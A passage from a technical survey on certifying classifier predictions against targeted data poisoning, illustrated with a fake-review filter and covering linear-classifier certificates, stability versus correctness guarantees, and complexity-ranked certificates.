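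The limit applies even to a learner built for one known distribution of inputs. With γ = δ = 1%, the limit rises by three percentage points, for example from about 6% to 9% for linear rules with 1,000 coordinates and η = 1%.

### Estimating coverage from the corrupted data

A marketplace may not trust any assumption about the distribution, or may have a hypothesis class for which nobody has calculated θ. It can then measure coverage by running the earlier test, agreement among all functions with error at most 3η on S', on many inputs. The procedure needs no new labels:

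1. Collect a random sample of new inputs that the attacker hasn't influenced.
2. Run the optimal learner on each and count those with an issued budget of at least 3η.
3. Subtract a margin for sampling error, which is about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 inputs at 95% confidence.

If the attacker corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data, true coverage is at least as high as the result, apart from the 5% chance of an unlucky sample. A high result is therefore a sound reason to deploy the filter, but a low result is harder to interpret because the test can underestimate coverage. For threshold rules with η = 5% and clean data, about 70% of inputs pass the test, although true coverage is 80%.

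An attacker can reduce the share of inputs that pass even further, but there is a limit. A function with error at most 3η on S' has error at most 4η on S, so every input in the certified region at budget 2η passes whatever the attacker does. For these thresholds, at least about 60% of inputs pass.

High coverage doesn't protect every review equally. With thresholds, the uncertified reviews are the ones closest to the boundary, so a seller who can adjust a review's score will aim for that range, and could do so even at 95% coverage.

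If the result is too low, more data may help, depending on how the attacker is limited. A seller with 100 fake reviews controls 1% of 10,000 reviews but only 0.1% of 100,000. If the seller's fakes grow in proportion to honest reviews, η stays the same and the extra data reduces only ε. To reduce η, the marketplace then has to make fake reviews harder to post.

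## Fast certificates for linear classifiers

A review filter that could certify 80% of inputs would still need to compute the certificates. For each review, the optimal learner has to search again for the rule with the fewest mistakes. For linear rules, this search is easy when some rule fits the data perfectly, but Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) note in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* that it is NP-hard on noisy data.

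Balcan and colleagues avoid both drawbacks, but they assume a weaker attacker and a particular kind of input distribution. Their learner for linear classifiers trains once, using a fast algorithm that tolerates corrupted data, and then certifies each input with a little arithmetic.

### A random share of the data

The weaker attacker comes from Valiant's malicious noise model. Each training example independently falls under the attacker's control with probability η. The attacker can replace those examples with anything, but the rest remain a random sample of clean data. With 10,000 reviews and η = 1%, the attacker controls about 100 reviews, and between 80 and 120 in roughly 95% of cases. This attacker resembles a seller who can post reviews but can't remove anyone else's.

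In the targeted version, the attacker sees the entire clean sample, the list of controlled examples and the test input before choosing the replacements. The learner must ensure that, with probability at least 1 − γ over the clean sample and the choice of controlled examples, every certificate at level η or above is correct, for every test input and every set of replacements.

A linear rule here is a vector w of length 1. It labels an input x by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and the absolute value of this sum is the distance from x to the boundary, which passes through the origin.

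The clean inputs must follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. A log-concave density has the form exp(−ψ(x)) for a convex function ψ, so it has a single peak and its tails fall off at least exponentially. In an isotropic distribution, the coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over a ball or a box qualify after rescaling, but data in two well-separated clusters do not.

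Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* gives a three-dimensional example in which the inputs lie on two parallel circles, each with its own label. To attack an input, the attacker relabels a short arc around it and the opposite arc on the other circle. A tilted plane then fits the corrupted data perfectly. For any fixed η above zero, given enough examples, this attack makes every learner that works on clean data wrong on nearly all inputs, even if the learner has unlimited computing time.

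Unlike the optimal learner, the fast learner uses the distribution of clean inputs to decide which inputs to certify. If that distribution is not log-concave, a certificate can be wrong even when h* is linear and the attacker stays within budget.

### Training once on corrupted data

The usual fast substitute for counting mistakes is the hinge loss. With labels written as y = 1 or y = −1, the loss of w on one example is

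max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩/τ).

The loss is zero if x is on the correct side of the boundary and at least τ away from it. Otherwise, the loss grows steadily as x moves toward the boundary and past it. An attacker can exploit this growth, because one mislabelled example far from the boundary can outweigh many correctly labelled ones. Awasthi and colleagues show that minimizing hinge loss alone reaches an error of ε only if the noise rate is at most of order ε²/√d. For d = 100 and ε = 10%, that is about 0.1%, ignoring constants.

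Their algorithm tolerates a noise rate proportional to ε itself, whatever the dimension. It improves w in rounds:

1. Keep only the training examples in a band around the current boundary.
2. Give each of these examples a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weighted examples have a small spread in every direction close to w. The weights may remove only a small share of the total.
3. Find the vector near w with the lowest weighted hinge loss, setting τ in proportion to the width of the band.
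4. Narrow the band by a constant factor and repeat.

Each round can focus on the band because the remaining candidate vectors hardly disagree outside it, so getting most of the band right is enough to cut the overall error by a constant factor. The weights limit the harm from examples with extreme positions, without the algorithm having to identify which examples were planted. Clean examples in a narrow band have little spread in directions close to w, so a planted example far out in one of those directions stands out. A suitable weighting always exists, since weight 1 for clean examples and 0 for planted ones would do, and a convex program finds one in polynomial time.

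The attacker may put every planted example inside the band, so the planted fraction of the band can grow as the band shrinks. If η = 1% and the band contains 20% of the clean inputs, about 5% of the examples in it may be planted. Once the band's share of inputs is comparable to η, the attacker can control a constant fraction of it, and further rounds make no progress. The final error is therefore at most C₀η for some constant C₀.

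The earlier methods that Awasthi and colleagues list tolerate a noise rate of order ε/d for arbitrary distributions (up to logarithmic factors) and ε³/log²(d/ε) for isotropic log-concave ones. No algorithm can tolerate more than ε/(1 + ε), so Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm is within a constant factor of the best possible.

### The margin test

A low error rate does not certify any particular input, since the errors could be anywhere. For linear rules on a log-concave distribution, however, a low error rate means that the learned boundary is close to the true one. Two unit vectors at angle φ give different labels to at least a fraction cφ of inputs, for some constant c > 0. So if w has error at most C₀η, its angle to the true vector w* is at most C₁η, where C₁ = C₀/c.

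The distance between two unit vectors is at most the angle between them. For any input with length ‖x‖ below α√d, this gives

|⟨w*, x⟩ − ⟨w, x⟩| ≤ ‖w* − w‖ · ‖x‖ < C₁αη√d.

Suppose x is at least C₁αη√d from the boundary of w. The inequality shows that replacing w with w* changes ⟨w, x⟩ by less than that, so its sign stays the same and w gives x the correct label. The learner certifies x at level η if x passes both the length test and the distance test, and abstains otherwise. Each prediction takes about 2d multiplications. To offer several budgets, the learner trains once per budget instead of once per review.

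The same inequality allows a simpler test, which uses the actual length of x and certifies x if |⟨w, x⟩| > C₁η‖x‖. It certifies every input that passes the original pair of tests, and possibly more.

To find the coverage, Balcan and colleagues have to allow for an attacker who turns w toward the target. Any w the attacker can induce is still within C₁η of w*, so an input of length below α√d always passes if it is at least 2C₁αη√d from the true boundary. Two groups of inputs may fail:

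- Inputs of length α√d or more have probability at most e^(1−α). Setting α = ln(1/(√d·η)) makes this e·√d·η.
- Inputs too close to the true boundary lie in a strip of width 4C₁αη√d. The distribution of distances from the boundary has density at most 1, so the strip's probability is at most its width.

Coverage is therefore at least

1 − √d·η · [e + 4C₁ ln(1/(√d·η))],

or 1 − Õ(√d·η), where Õ hides constants and logarithms. One version of the paper prints the loss in the theorem as Õ(√(dη)), but the proof puts only d under the root. The difference is large: for d = 9 and η = 1%, √d·η is 0.03 and √(dη) is 0.3.

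### Removing the random choices

Balcan and colleagues could not use the training algorithm exactly as published, because a certificate requires a single run to succeed for every possible set of replacements at once. Awasthi and colleagues had proved only that the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, over its own random choices, against any given attacker who doesn't know those choices in advance.

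Suppose a randomized algorithm fails on each corrupted data set with probability 1%. There are infinitely many ways to corrupt the data, and each set of random choices may fail on a different one. An attacker who knows the random choices could pick a data set on which they fail, so the low failure probability would offer no protection.

The random choices came from step 3. To save labels, the original algorithm drew a random sample of the weighted examples and requested labels only for those. Balcan and colleagues use the labels of all the examples in the band, which makes the algorithm deterministic but requires more labels, though still a polynomial number.

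The rest of the analysis needed little change. It relies on the clean examples being a random sample and on a limit on how many planted examples can be in each band. Both conditions hold even if the attacker sees the whole sample first. But if the attacker chooses which examples to replace, the remaining clean examples are no longer a random sample, so the theorem does not cover that case.

### How far the fast certificate is from the limit

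Balcan and colleagues also prove a limit for learners of any speed under malicious noise. For η up to 1/2 and a large enough sample, expected coverage is at most

Pr[x ∈ A(η/(1 − η) − ε)] + 2γ + 2δ,

where A(r) is again the agreement region of the rules that differ from h* on at most a share r of inputs.

The attack behind this limit cancels clean examples by adding copies with the opposite label. Suppose the attacker controls 100 of 10,000 examples, and a rival rule h' differs from h* on 1/99 of inputs. The two rules then disagree on about 100 of the 9,900 clean examples. The attacker can cancel all of these, so the learner can't certify any input on which h* and h' differ. As with add-only attacks, the radius is about η instead of 2η.

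The fast learner has the right dependence on η and d, but its usefulness can depend on the constants. The table assumes inputs spread evenly over a ball, where C₁ = πC₀, and uses the simpler margin test. For two possible values of C₀, it shows the share of inputs guaranteed to get a certificate whatever the attacker does, alongside the limit for any learner. It leaves out sampling error and failure probabilities.

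| Coordinates d | Noise rate η | Limit for any learner | Fast learner, C₀ = 2 | Fast learner, C₀ = 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 1% | 93% | 73% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 92% | 69% | 5% |

Awasthi and colleagues prove that a suitable constant C₁ exists but do not compute it. The margin test contains C₁, so a marketplace can't run the test until someone works out a valid value. If the marketplace guesses a value that is too low, some certificates may be wrong.

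### An earlier certificate with explicit constants

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* had already certified linear rules for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Its learner finds the rule with the fewest mistakes and measures the angle φ between the input and the rule's boundary. Any linear rule that gives the input the other label differs from the learned rule on at least a share φ/π of inputs. Each corrupted example can reduce the difference in mistakes between two rules by two, so the learner certifies a budget of φ/(2π) − ε/2, where ε allows for sampling error.

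Against an attacker who replaces a fraction η of the examples, its coverage is at least

1 − 2√(2π)·√d·η − √(2πd)·ε.

With d = 9 and η = 1%, this is about 85% for a very large sample, close to the 86–87% that the optimal learner achieves. The paper also proves that an attacker who relabels a fraction 20/√d of the examples can make any learner that returns a linear rule and works on clean data err on at least 99% of inputs. This fraction shrinks as the dimension grows, and for d = 10,000 it is 20%.

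Balcan and colleagues list three improvements over this result. Their certificates work for every isotropic log-concave distribution, their learner runs in polynomial time, and it certifies that the label is correct. The older certificate only certifies stability, which can be useless on its own. For example, a filter that labels every review fake, whatever its training data, could truthfully issue stability certificates with unlimited budgets and still be wrong about every genuine review.

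The older result is stronger in two respects. It covers an attacker who chooses which examples to replace, and all its constants are known. It also needs only one exact training run, after which each certificate is a simple angle calculation, but that run requires solving the NP-hard problem.

### What newer algorithms could add

Several recent algorithms learn linear classifiers (halfspaces) from corrupted data. They bound average error, so certifying an individual prediction would need further steps, including a guarantee that one run succeeds for every possible attack.

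A smaller C₀ would help most. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) gives a learner whose error is within any chosen constant factor of the best possible, for functions built from a fixed number of linear rules, when the attacker corrupts only labels. With a factor just above 1, the learned function would disagree with slightly more than a fraction η of the labels. Since h* disagrees with at most η, the two would differ on little more than 2η of inputs, so C₀ would be about 2. According to the paper, some constant factor is unavoidable for algorithms that are polynomial in every parameter, even on Gaussian inputs.

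For attackers who choose which examples to replace, *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) improves on earlier efficient algorithms, all of which had error of at least 2η. Randomized rules can achieve error as low as 3η/2, below the 2η limit for deterministic rules. An algorithm of this kind could extend fast certificates to the stronger attacker, but the margin test requires a single vector w, so it can't use a randomized rule directly.

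The factor-of-two result of Blanc and colleagues can't be used to convert the existing algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues, because the result requires an algorithm that ignores contradictory pairs. This algorithm doesn't ignore them, since two copies of a distant input with opposite labels add a hinge loss that depends on w.

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) also handles replacement attacks, for inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Its error bound is polynomial in η, which is weaker than a bound proportional to η. The margin test would fail on these inputs even with a proportional bound, because low error does not imply a small angle between weight vectors. For example, in three dimensions, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.4, 0.4) give the same label to all eight possible inputs, yet the angle between them is about 30 degrees.

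The theorem requires the boundary to pass through the mean, so it does not cover a review filter for a marketplace where 5% of reviews are fake. On a log-concave distribution, each side of such a boundary contains at least 1/e of the inputs, about 37%. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) removes this requirement and the need for isotropic inputs, while keeping the error within a constant factor of the best possible. Its algorithm outputs a linear rule, as the margin test requires, but it is randomized and handles only corrupted labels. A certificate would also need a bound on how far the boundary can shift.

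It may also be possible to train on fewer examples. Balcan and colleagues guarantee only that the number needed is polynomial in d and 1/η, and *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) works on reducing it. Using fewer examples would reduce the resources needed for training without changing the C₀η radius.

Data with a gap around the boundary may allow much lower error. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) assumes such a gap and conditions on the distribution, and tolerates a constant noise rate however small the target error ε is. This does not contradict the limit for malicious noise, because a gap can rule out every rival that differs from h* on only a small share of inputs. But with a gap, a small error no longer implies a small angle, since the boundary can turn within the gap without causing any errors, so a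 certificate would need a direct bound on the angle.

*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends this approach to rules that use only s of the d coordinates, using on the order of s² log⁵ d examples. Given a bound on the angle, such rules would also allow a smaller margin, because two of them differ in at most 2s weights. The margin inequality can therefore use the length of the 2s largest coordinates of x instead of ‖x‖.

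## Classes that can be learned but not certified

For linear rules on a log-concave distribution, a learner that keeps its error low under attack can also certify most inputs. Roughly the same is true of every class for stability certificates, as long as the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the amount of data, but for correctness certificates it fails even for a class with VC dimension 1.

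### What a stability certificate guarantees

A stability certificate for an input consists of a label y and a number b. It guarantees that an attacker would have to change at least b training examples to make the learner predict anything other than y. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, by Ji Gao, Amin Karbasi and Mohammad Mahmoody, requires this to hold whether or not y is the true label.

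If the attacker replaces examples, the certificate also works backwards. Suppose the learner trained on S', which differs from the clean sample S in fewer than b examples. Training on S would then have given the same label, so the attacker did not cause this prediction. (If the attacker can only add examples, undoing the attack means removing some, so the user needs a certificate against removals.)

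A filter that gives every review the same label is perfectly stable, however often it is wrong. Balcan and colleagues use such a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of certificate. A learner that always outputs "negative" with a budget of 0 or more is not robustly-reliable, unless the all-negative function is the only one in H.

Gao and colleagues measure accuracy separately, using "certified correctness" at b, the share of inputs on which the prediction is right and the stability budget is at least b. If 5% of reviews are fake, a filter that labels every review genuine scores 95% at every b, but a user can't tell which of its certified predictions are wrong. Their definition of certifiable learning excludes such learners by requiring certified correctness of at least 1 − ε, given enough data, for every distribution whose labels come from a function in H. So the assumption that h* is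 in H affects how many predictions are right, but each stability certificate is valid without it.

Hanneke and colleagues combine stability with accuracy in a simple bound. If a learner is wrong on a share ε of inputs without an attack, and an attacker can change its prediction on a share σ, targeted attacks can succeed on at most ε + σ of inputs. A filter with 2% error and 5% unstable predictions is therefore wrong on at most 7% of reviews, even if the attacker poisons the data afresh for each one. But the kettle review may be among the 2% that the filter gets wrong even without an attack.

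### Budgets that grow more slowly than the data

Gao and colleagues prove that any class learnable from clean data remains learnable under targeted attacks if b/m goes to zero as m grows. For example, b could be √m, which is 100 examples out of 10,000 but only 1,000 out of a million. They prove two versions, which differ in what the attacker knows about the learner's random choices.

In one version, the attacker doesn't know the learner's random choices. The learner picks √(m/b) of the m training examples at random and trains only on those, where b is the number of examples the attacker can corrupt. With a million reviews and b = 100, it trains on 100 reviews, and the chance that any of them is corrupt is at most 1%. If the original learner always returns a function in H, so does this one. However, the theorem provides no certificates, and the method depends on secrecy, because an attacker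 who knew which 100 reviews the learner would pick could corrupt all of them.

In the other version, the attacker knows the random choices, and the learner issues stability certificates. It splits the data into √(bm) parts, trains a classifier on each part, and predicts by majority vote. In the same example, this gives 10,000 parts with 100 reviews each. An attacker who replaces 100 reviews can affect at most 100 parts, or 1% of the votes. If 9,000 classifiers vote "fake", the attacker has to change at least 4,000 votes to remove the majority, so the certificate is 4,000. However, a majority vote of functions in H may not itself be in H.

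This version needs no randomness if the attacker leaves the examples in order. If the attacker can also shuffle them, the learner applies a random hash function to each example's content to choose its part. One replacement can then affect two parts, the one that loses the old example and the one that gains the new one. The paper's formula for the certificate still counts only one affected part, so a safe certificate would be about half as large.

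Both theorems are about what is possible with enough data, and the amount required can be large. Suppose the base learner needs n clean examples to reach an error of ε/12 with a failure probability of ε/12. The voting learner then needs at least n² examples for each corrupted one, even in the simpler case without shuffling. If n is 500, it needs at least 250,000 examples for each corrupted one.

A learner can achieve low error without keeping its random choices secret. Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any learner that relies on secrecy into one that has equally low error when the attacker sees its random choices. The new learner draws one random number r between 0 and 1, and predicts 1 on an input if the original learner would have predicted 1 with probability at least r. For any target, the data set that maximizes the original learner's chance of error is the best attack for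 every value of r, so seeing r doesn't help the attacker. The conversion doesn't add certificates.

### Budgets that grow in proportion to the data

If the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data, however small, the general theorem fails. Gao and colleagues prove this with the earlier example of two parallel circles, in which the attacker relabels two short arcs. The corrupted sample looks exactly like a clean sample from a different distribution that also has a linear rule. A learner that eventually gets every such distribution right must follow the planted labels, so it will be wrong about the target. More data doesn't help, because it lets the learner fit the planted arcs more closely. Hiding the random choices doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't use them.

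The theorem applies only to learners whose error on clean data goes to zero, and Gao and colleagues left open what a learner could achieve if a small constant error were allowed. Hanneke and colleagues answered this with a voting learner that limits each part to about 1/(7η) examples, however much data is available. Its error under attack is at most 42vη. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because each classifier is trained on too little data to learn very small regions, so the learner's error may not go to zero even on clean data. They also proved that for some distributions every learner has error of at least vη/32, as long as this is below 1%. These distributions contain inputs so rare that the attacker can usually relabel every copy of a given one in the sample. For lines in the plane and η = 0.1%, the lower bound is about 0.01% and the upper bound is 12.6%.

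### Zero error and no certificates

For correctness certificates, the gap between learning and certifying can be as wide as possible. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and H consists of the all-negative function and, for each point a, the function h_a that is positive only at a. The VC dimension of H is 1, because H can label any single point either way but no function in H is positive on two points.

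A learner can trivially learn this class by always answering "negative". Whichever function in H is true, a random input has probability zero of being its positive point, so the error rate is zero. The learner ignores its training data, so its error stays at zero even if the attacker corrupts every example.

Yet no robustly-reliable learner can certify any input outside the training data, even at a budget of zero:

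1. Draw m clean examples. With probability 1, all of them are negative.
2. Take any input x that is not among them. The all-negative function and h_x both fit the sample perfectly, but they disagree on x.
3. Either could be the true function, so the learner has to abstain on x.

At a budget of zero, the learner can certify only the m training inputs, which have probability zero of being drawn again, so its coverage is zero for any m. At a budget of one corrupted example, it can't certify even those inputs, because the attacker might have changed the label of the one positive point.

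As before, letting the guarantee fail with a small probability γ hardly helps: expected coverage is then at most 2γ.

Abstaining is unnecessary for randomly drawn inputs, where "negative" is right with probability 1, but it matters when a targeted attacker chooses the input. If the one positive point is the seller's fake review, the seller can submit exactly that review, and a learner with zero error on random inputs will get it wrong every time.

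This result depends on the distribution being continuous. Suppose instead that there are only 1,000 possible inputs, all equally likely, and 10,000 clean examples. Each input then appears about ten times. If the true function is all-negative, h_x contradicts about ten examples, so a typical input is in the certified region for up to four replacements.

### Why VC dimension is not enough

VC dimension determines how much data it takes to find one function with a low error rate. A learner can certify an input only if all the functions with a low enough error rate agree on it, and VC dimension doesn't control where they disagree. For example, any two functions in the single-point class differ on a random input with probability zero, but for every input, some pair of functions in the class disagrees on it.

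For the single-point class, the disagreement region has probability 1 at every radius, so the disagreement coefficient takes its largest possible value, 1/r₀. Threshold rules have the same VC dimension, but their disagreement region has probability only 2r at radius r.

Intervals show that certification depends on the true function as well as the class. Suppose a review is fake if its score falls in some interval, but no reviews are currently fake, so the true interval is empty. Any new review has a score between two training scores (or beyond the last one), and a short enough interval around it fits the clean data perfectly. The filter therefore has to abstain on every new review, and coverage is zero at any budget. This is the extreme case of Hanneke's calculation for intervals, in which 1.5% of reviews were fake and coverage fell to zero only at a budget of about 1%.

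| Class and true function | VC dimension | Probability of disagreement at small radius r | Coverage at η = 1%, large sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2r | 96% |
| Single points, all-negative | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Intervals, half of inputs positive | 2 | 4r | 92% |
| Intervals, empty | 2 | 1 | 0% |

If a clean sample of 1,000 reviews contains exactly one fake, every interval that fits the sample must contain that review and stop before the nearest genuine ones on either side. At a budget of zero, the filter can then certify about 99.8% of new reviews. One fake is not enough at any higher budget. To certify even one new review against b replacements, the clean sample needs more than 2b fakes, because a tiny interval somewhere else disagrees with the sample only on the fakes.

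A sharper analysis would not make these classes certifiable. For clean data, *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) tightens the bounds on the best possible coverage, typically by at least a logarithmic factor, but that coverage is still 1 minus the probability of the disagreement region. Replacing the disagreement coefficient with another measure from active learning doesn't help in the worst case either. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* shows that almost all of these measures have the same worst-case value, the star number, which is infinite for both single points and intervals.

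### The case for each certificate

A marketplace wants to know whether a review is fake, and only a correctness certificate addresses that question. A correctness certificate can also have a larger budget than a stability certificate for the same prediction. On clean data, the optimal learner certified the kettle review as fake with a budget of 19, but relabelling ten reviews was enough to force a tie, so the prediction is stable against only nine changes.

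The budgets differ because the two certificates have to cover different data sets. A stability certificate has to cover every data set within b changes of the observed one. A correctness certificate has to cover only those that some function in H fits perfectly, since the clean sample must be one of them. The nearest such data set in which the kettle review is genuine is 20 changes away.

This advantage comes entirely from assuming that h* is in H. If the assumption is false, a correctness certificate can be wrong even when nobody has poisoned the data, and the user may get no warning. A stability certificate remains valid, because it depends only on how the learner responds to changes in its training data.

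For the same reason, stability is a meaningful property of any model, including a neural network for which nobody can name a plausible H. Every prediction of every deterministic learner has a largest number of changes that it can withstand. Hanneke and colleagues point out that finding this number can require checking infinitely many data sets, and Gupta and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for label changes and linear classifiers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) nevertheless presents a general method for computing exact certificates for standard training under a broad class of attacks. An earlier method for graph neural networks was exact only in the limit of infinitely wide networks.

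Someone who doubts that h* is in H could make H larger, but the learner may then be unable to certify any predictions. Suppose the marketplace wants to allow for one exception to its threshold rule, a single score at which the rule gives the wrong label. Adding all such functions to H raises the VC dimension only from 1 to 3, so the class is still easy to learn. But for any new review, and for each threshold rule that fits the data, H now contains another function that differs from the rule only on that review. The learner therefore can't certify either label, and coverage falls from 1 − 4η to zero.

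The marketplace may still consider the twin far less plausible than the plain threshold. The definition of a robustly-reliable learner cannot express this, since a function is either in H or not. Blum and Saless changed the definition so that the guarantee can depend on how complex the true function is.

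## Guarantees for flexible models

The original learner can certify almost no predictions when H is flexible enough to fit the training data along with either label for a new input. Many popular models are that flexible. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, can fit any data set without contradictory examples, and a large enough neural network usually can too.

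A smaller H restores certificates, but the user must decide in advance which functions are possible. In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners*, the published version of their 2024 paper, Blum and Saless (2026) rank functions by a numerical measure of complexity instead of excluding them, so H can contain every function. The output shows how complex the true function would have to be for the prediction to be wrong.

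### Two levels of complexity

The user supplies a corruption budget b along with the input x. The learner outputs a label y and two numbers, c_low and c_high, that meet these conditions:

- Some function with complexity c_low gives x the label y and makes at most b mistakes on S'.
- Every function that gives x a different label and makes at most b mistakes on S' has a complexity of at least c_high.

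The label y is correct if the attacker added at most b examples and h* has complexity below c_high. As before, h* then makes at most b mistakes on S', and every function that makes at most b mistakes on S' and has complexity below c_high gives x the label y. If c_high is no greater than c_low, the learner abstains.

In the kettle example, the training data, sorted by suspicion score, were 40 genuine reviews followed by 60 fake ones, and the kettle review fell between reviews 60 and 61. Now let H contain every function of the score, and let a function's complexity be its number of alternations, the number of times its label switches as the score rises. A threshold rule has one alternation. A function can fit the data perfectly and still label the kettle review genuine by making an exception for that one score, but it then has three alternations. At b = 0, the learner therefore outputs (fake,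 1, 3), where the original learner would have to abstain. This means that the review is fake if the true function has fewer than three alternations.

The output is the same for every budget up to 19. At b = 20, a threshold above the kettle review comes within the mistake limit, so either label is possible with one alternation, and the learner abstains.

The original definition is the special case in which functions in H have complexity 0 and all others have infinite complexity. Conversely, the original learner could issue each new certificate if H contained only the functions with complexity below c_high. The new learner finds the highest such limit for each input, so the user doesn't have to choose one beforehand. In the single-point example, where the original learner had zero coverage, the new learner labels a new input negative with levels 0 and 2. That certificate does not apply if the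 true function has a single positive point, because such a function has two alternations.

### The best possible learner

The generic algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the least complex function that makes at most b mistakes on S'. Its complexity is c_low.
2. Output the label y that this function gives x.
3. Find the least complex function that makes at most b mistakes on S' and gives x a different label. Its complexity is c_high.

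Blum and Saless prove that no learner can certify more inputs. Suppose that, for some level c, two functions with complexity at most c each make at most b mistakes on S' but disagree on x. Whatever label a learner outputs for x, one of the two functions contradicts it. So c_high can't be above c, and no learner can guarantee its label for true functions with complexity c.

Suppose at least one of these functions exists and they all agree on x. Step 1 finds a function with complexity at most c. Any function within the mistake limit that contradicts it on x must have complexity above c, so c_low ≤ c < c_high. The algorithm never uses c, so it is optimal at every complexity level at once.

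The same argument gives the certified region for a clean sample S. If h* has complexity c, then

certified region at b = agreement region of {h : h has complexity at most c and at most b mistakes on S}.

This is the earlier limit for attackers who can only add data, except that it counts only functions no more complex than h*. As before, the attacker can't shrink the region by adding examples, because added examples can only remove functions from the set. Blum and Saless state this theorem for complexity measures that depend only on the function. Their result for the observed sample S' also covers measures that depend on x or the training data.

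The algorithm's running time depends on the measure, because each step is a search over functions. For three measures, Blum and Saless found ways to search without retraining a model for each input.

### Counting alternations

When each input is a single number, such as a suspicion score, the learner can count alternations with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling a table with the answers to smaller ones. Number the m training reviews in order of score. Let L_fake(i, j) be the fewest alternations on reviews 1 to i for a function that calls review i fake and makes at most j mistakes on those reviews. Define L_genuine(i, j) in the same way. The program works from left to right:

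L_fake(i, j) = min{L_fake(i − 1, j′), L_genuine(i − 1, j′) + 1}.

Here j′ = j if review i is labeled "fake" in the data. If it is labeled "genuine", calling it fake uses one of the j mistakes, so j′ = j − 1. The program fills another pair of tables, for reviews i to m, from right to left.

A new review falls between two training reviews. The learner finds the lowest complexity at which the new review could be genuine by trying every way to divide the b mistakes between the left and right sides, and both labels for each neighbour. For each combination, it adds up the alternations on the left, those on the right, and any switches between the new review and its neighbours. It then does the same for "fake".

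For the kettle review at b = 19, one way to call it genuine with the fewest alternations is to leave both neighbours fake. This takes one alternation on the left, none on the right and two around the new review. Calling all 60 reviews on the left genuine would take two fewer alternations, but it takes 20 mistakes.

Once the learner has found the new review's place in the order, it needs only 8(b + 1) sums. For b = 19, that is 160 sums, regardless of how many training reviews the marketplace has. Computing the output for every budget up to b_max takes about b_max² steps. Blum and Saless also point to a faster method that takes roughly (b_max + c_max)^1.5 steps, where c_max is the largest entry in the tables.

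Their example has 16 training points whose labels alternate seven times. The test point has positive neighbours on both sides. These are some of the outputs:

| Budget b | Label | c_low | c_high |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | positive | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | positive | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | positive | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | abstain | 1 | 1 |
| 7–8 | negative | 0 | 1 |
| 9–16 | abstain | 0 | 0 |

(The paper prints the level in the last row as 1. It must be 0, because a larger budget only admits more functions and so can't raise the lowest complexity.)

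The levels fall as b rises, so a user who allows for more poisoning has to assume a simpler true function. The label also changes, from positive at b = 5 to negative at b = 7. These certificates are consistent because they can't both apply. The one for b = 7 requires the true function to be constant, but that function has at least one alternation if at most five examples are corrupt.

For random data, Blum and Saless also bound the number of examples needed for high coverage. Suppose h* has c alternations, with at least a share ε/(2c) of inputs on each side of every alternation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region contains at least 1 − ε of inputs if the number of clean examples is at least

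(2c/ε) · [2(b + 1) + 8 ln(2c/δ)].

The sample size is of order (b + 1)c/ε, ignoring logarithms. The proof marks off an interval with probability ε/(2c) on each side of every alternation of h*. A sample of this size probably has at least b + 1 examples in every interval, so a function with at most b mistakes gets at least one example right in each. It must therefore switch labels near every alternation of h*. If it has only c alternations, all of them are near those of h*, so it agrees with h* outside the marked intervals.

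With four alternations, 100 planted reviews and ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives about 39,000 clean reviews. If the alternations are far apart, true coverage would be closer to 98% than 95%, because a rival function can move an alternation past only about 100 reviews in either direction. But the condition on the intervals fails for a true function with one positive point, and coverage at that function's complexity is then zero.

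### Distance from the input to the boundary

Most filters use many features of a review, so they can't order reviews along a line, but they can still measure the distance between two reviews. The local margin of a function at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the function labels differently. If the margin is r, the complexity is 1/r, so it depends only on how close the function's boundary comes to x, and a closer boundary means higher complexity.

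The least complex function that gives x the label y has a margin equal to the distance from x to the (b + 1)st closest training example with a label other than y. No function within the mistake limit can have a larger margin, because it must get at least one of the b + 1 closest such examples right. A function reaches this margin if it gives the label y to every input less than that distance from x and follows the training labels elsewhere.

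For example, suppose b = 50, the 51st closest review labeled "fake" is at distance 0.2 from the kettle review, and the 51st closest labeled "genuine" is at distance 0.5. The label "fake" has complexity 1/0.5 = 2, and "genuine" has complexity 1/0.2 = 5, so the output is (fake, 2, 5). At most 50 of the 51 closest reviews labeled "fake" are planted, so at least one of them really is fake. If the true function gives the same label to everything within slightly more than 0.2 of the kettle review, the kettle review is fake too.

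With two labels and no ties, this prediction is the same as a majority vote of the 2b + 1 nearest training examples, because the label with at least b + 1 of those examples is the one whose (b + 1)st nearest example is closer. The certificate adds the condition under which the vote is right. As b grows, the vote includes more distant examples, which can change the result. In an example by Blum and Saless, the learner abstains at b = 0, predicts "positive" for b from 1 to 6, and "negative" for b from 7 to 16.

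A seller can try to change the vote by planting 50 reviews labelled genuine right next to the kettle review. The 51st closest review labelled genuine is then the closest one the seller didn't plant. If it is further away than the 51st closest review labelled fake, the prediction is still "fake".

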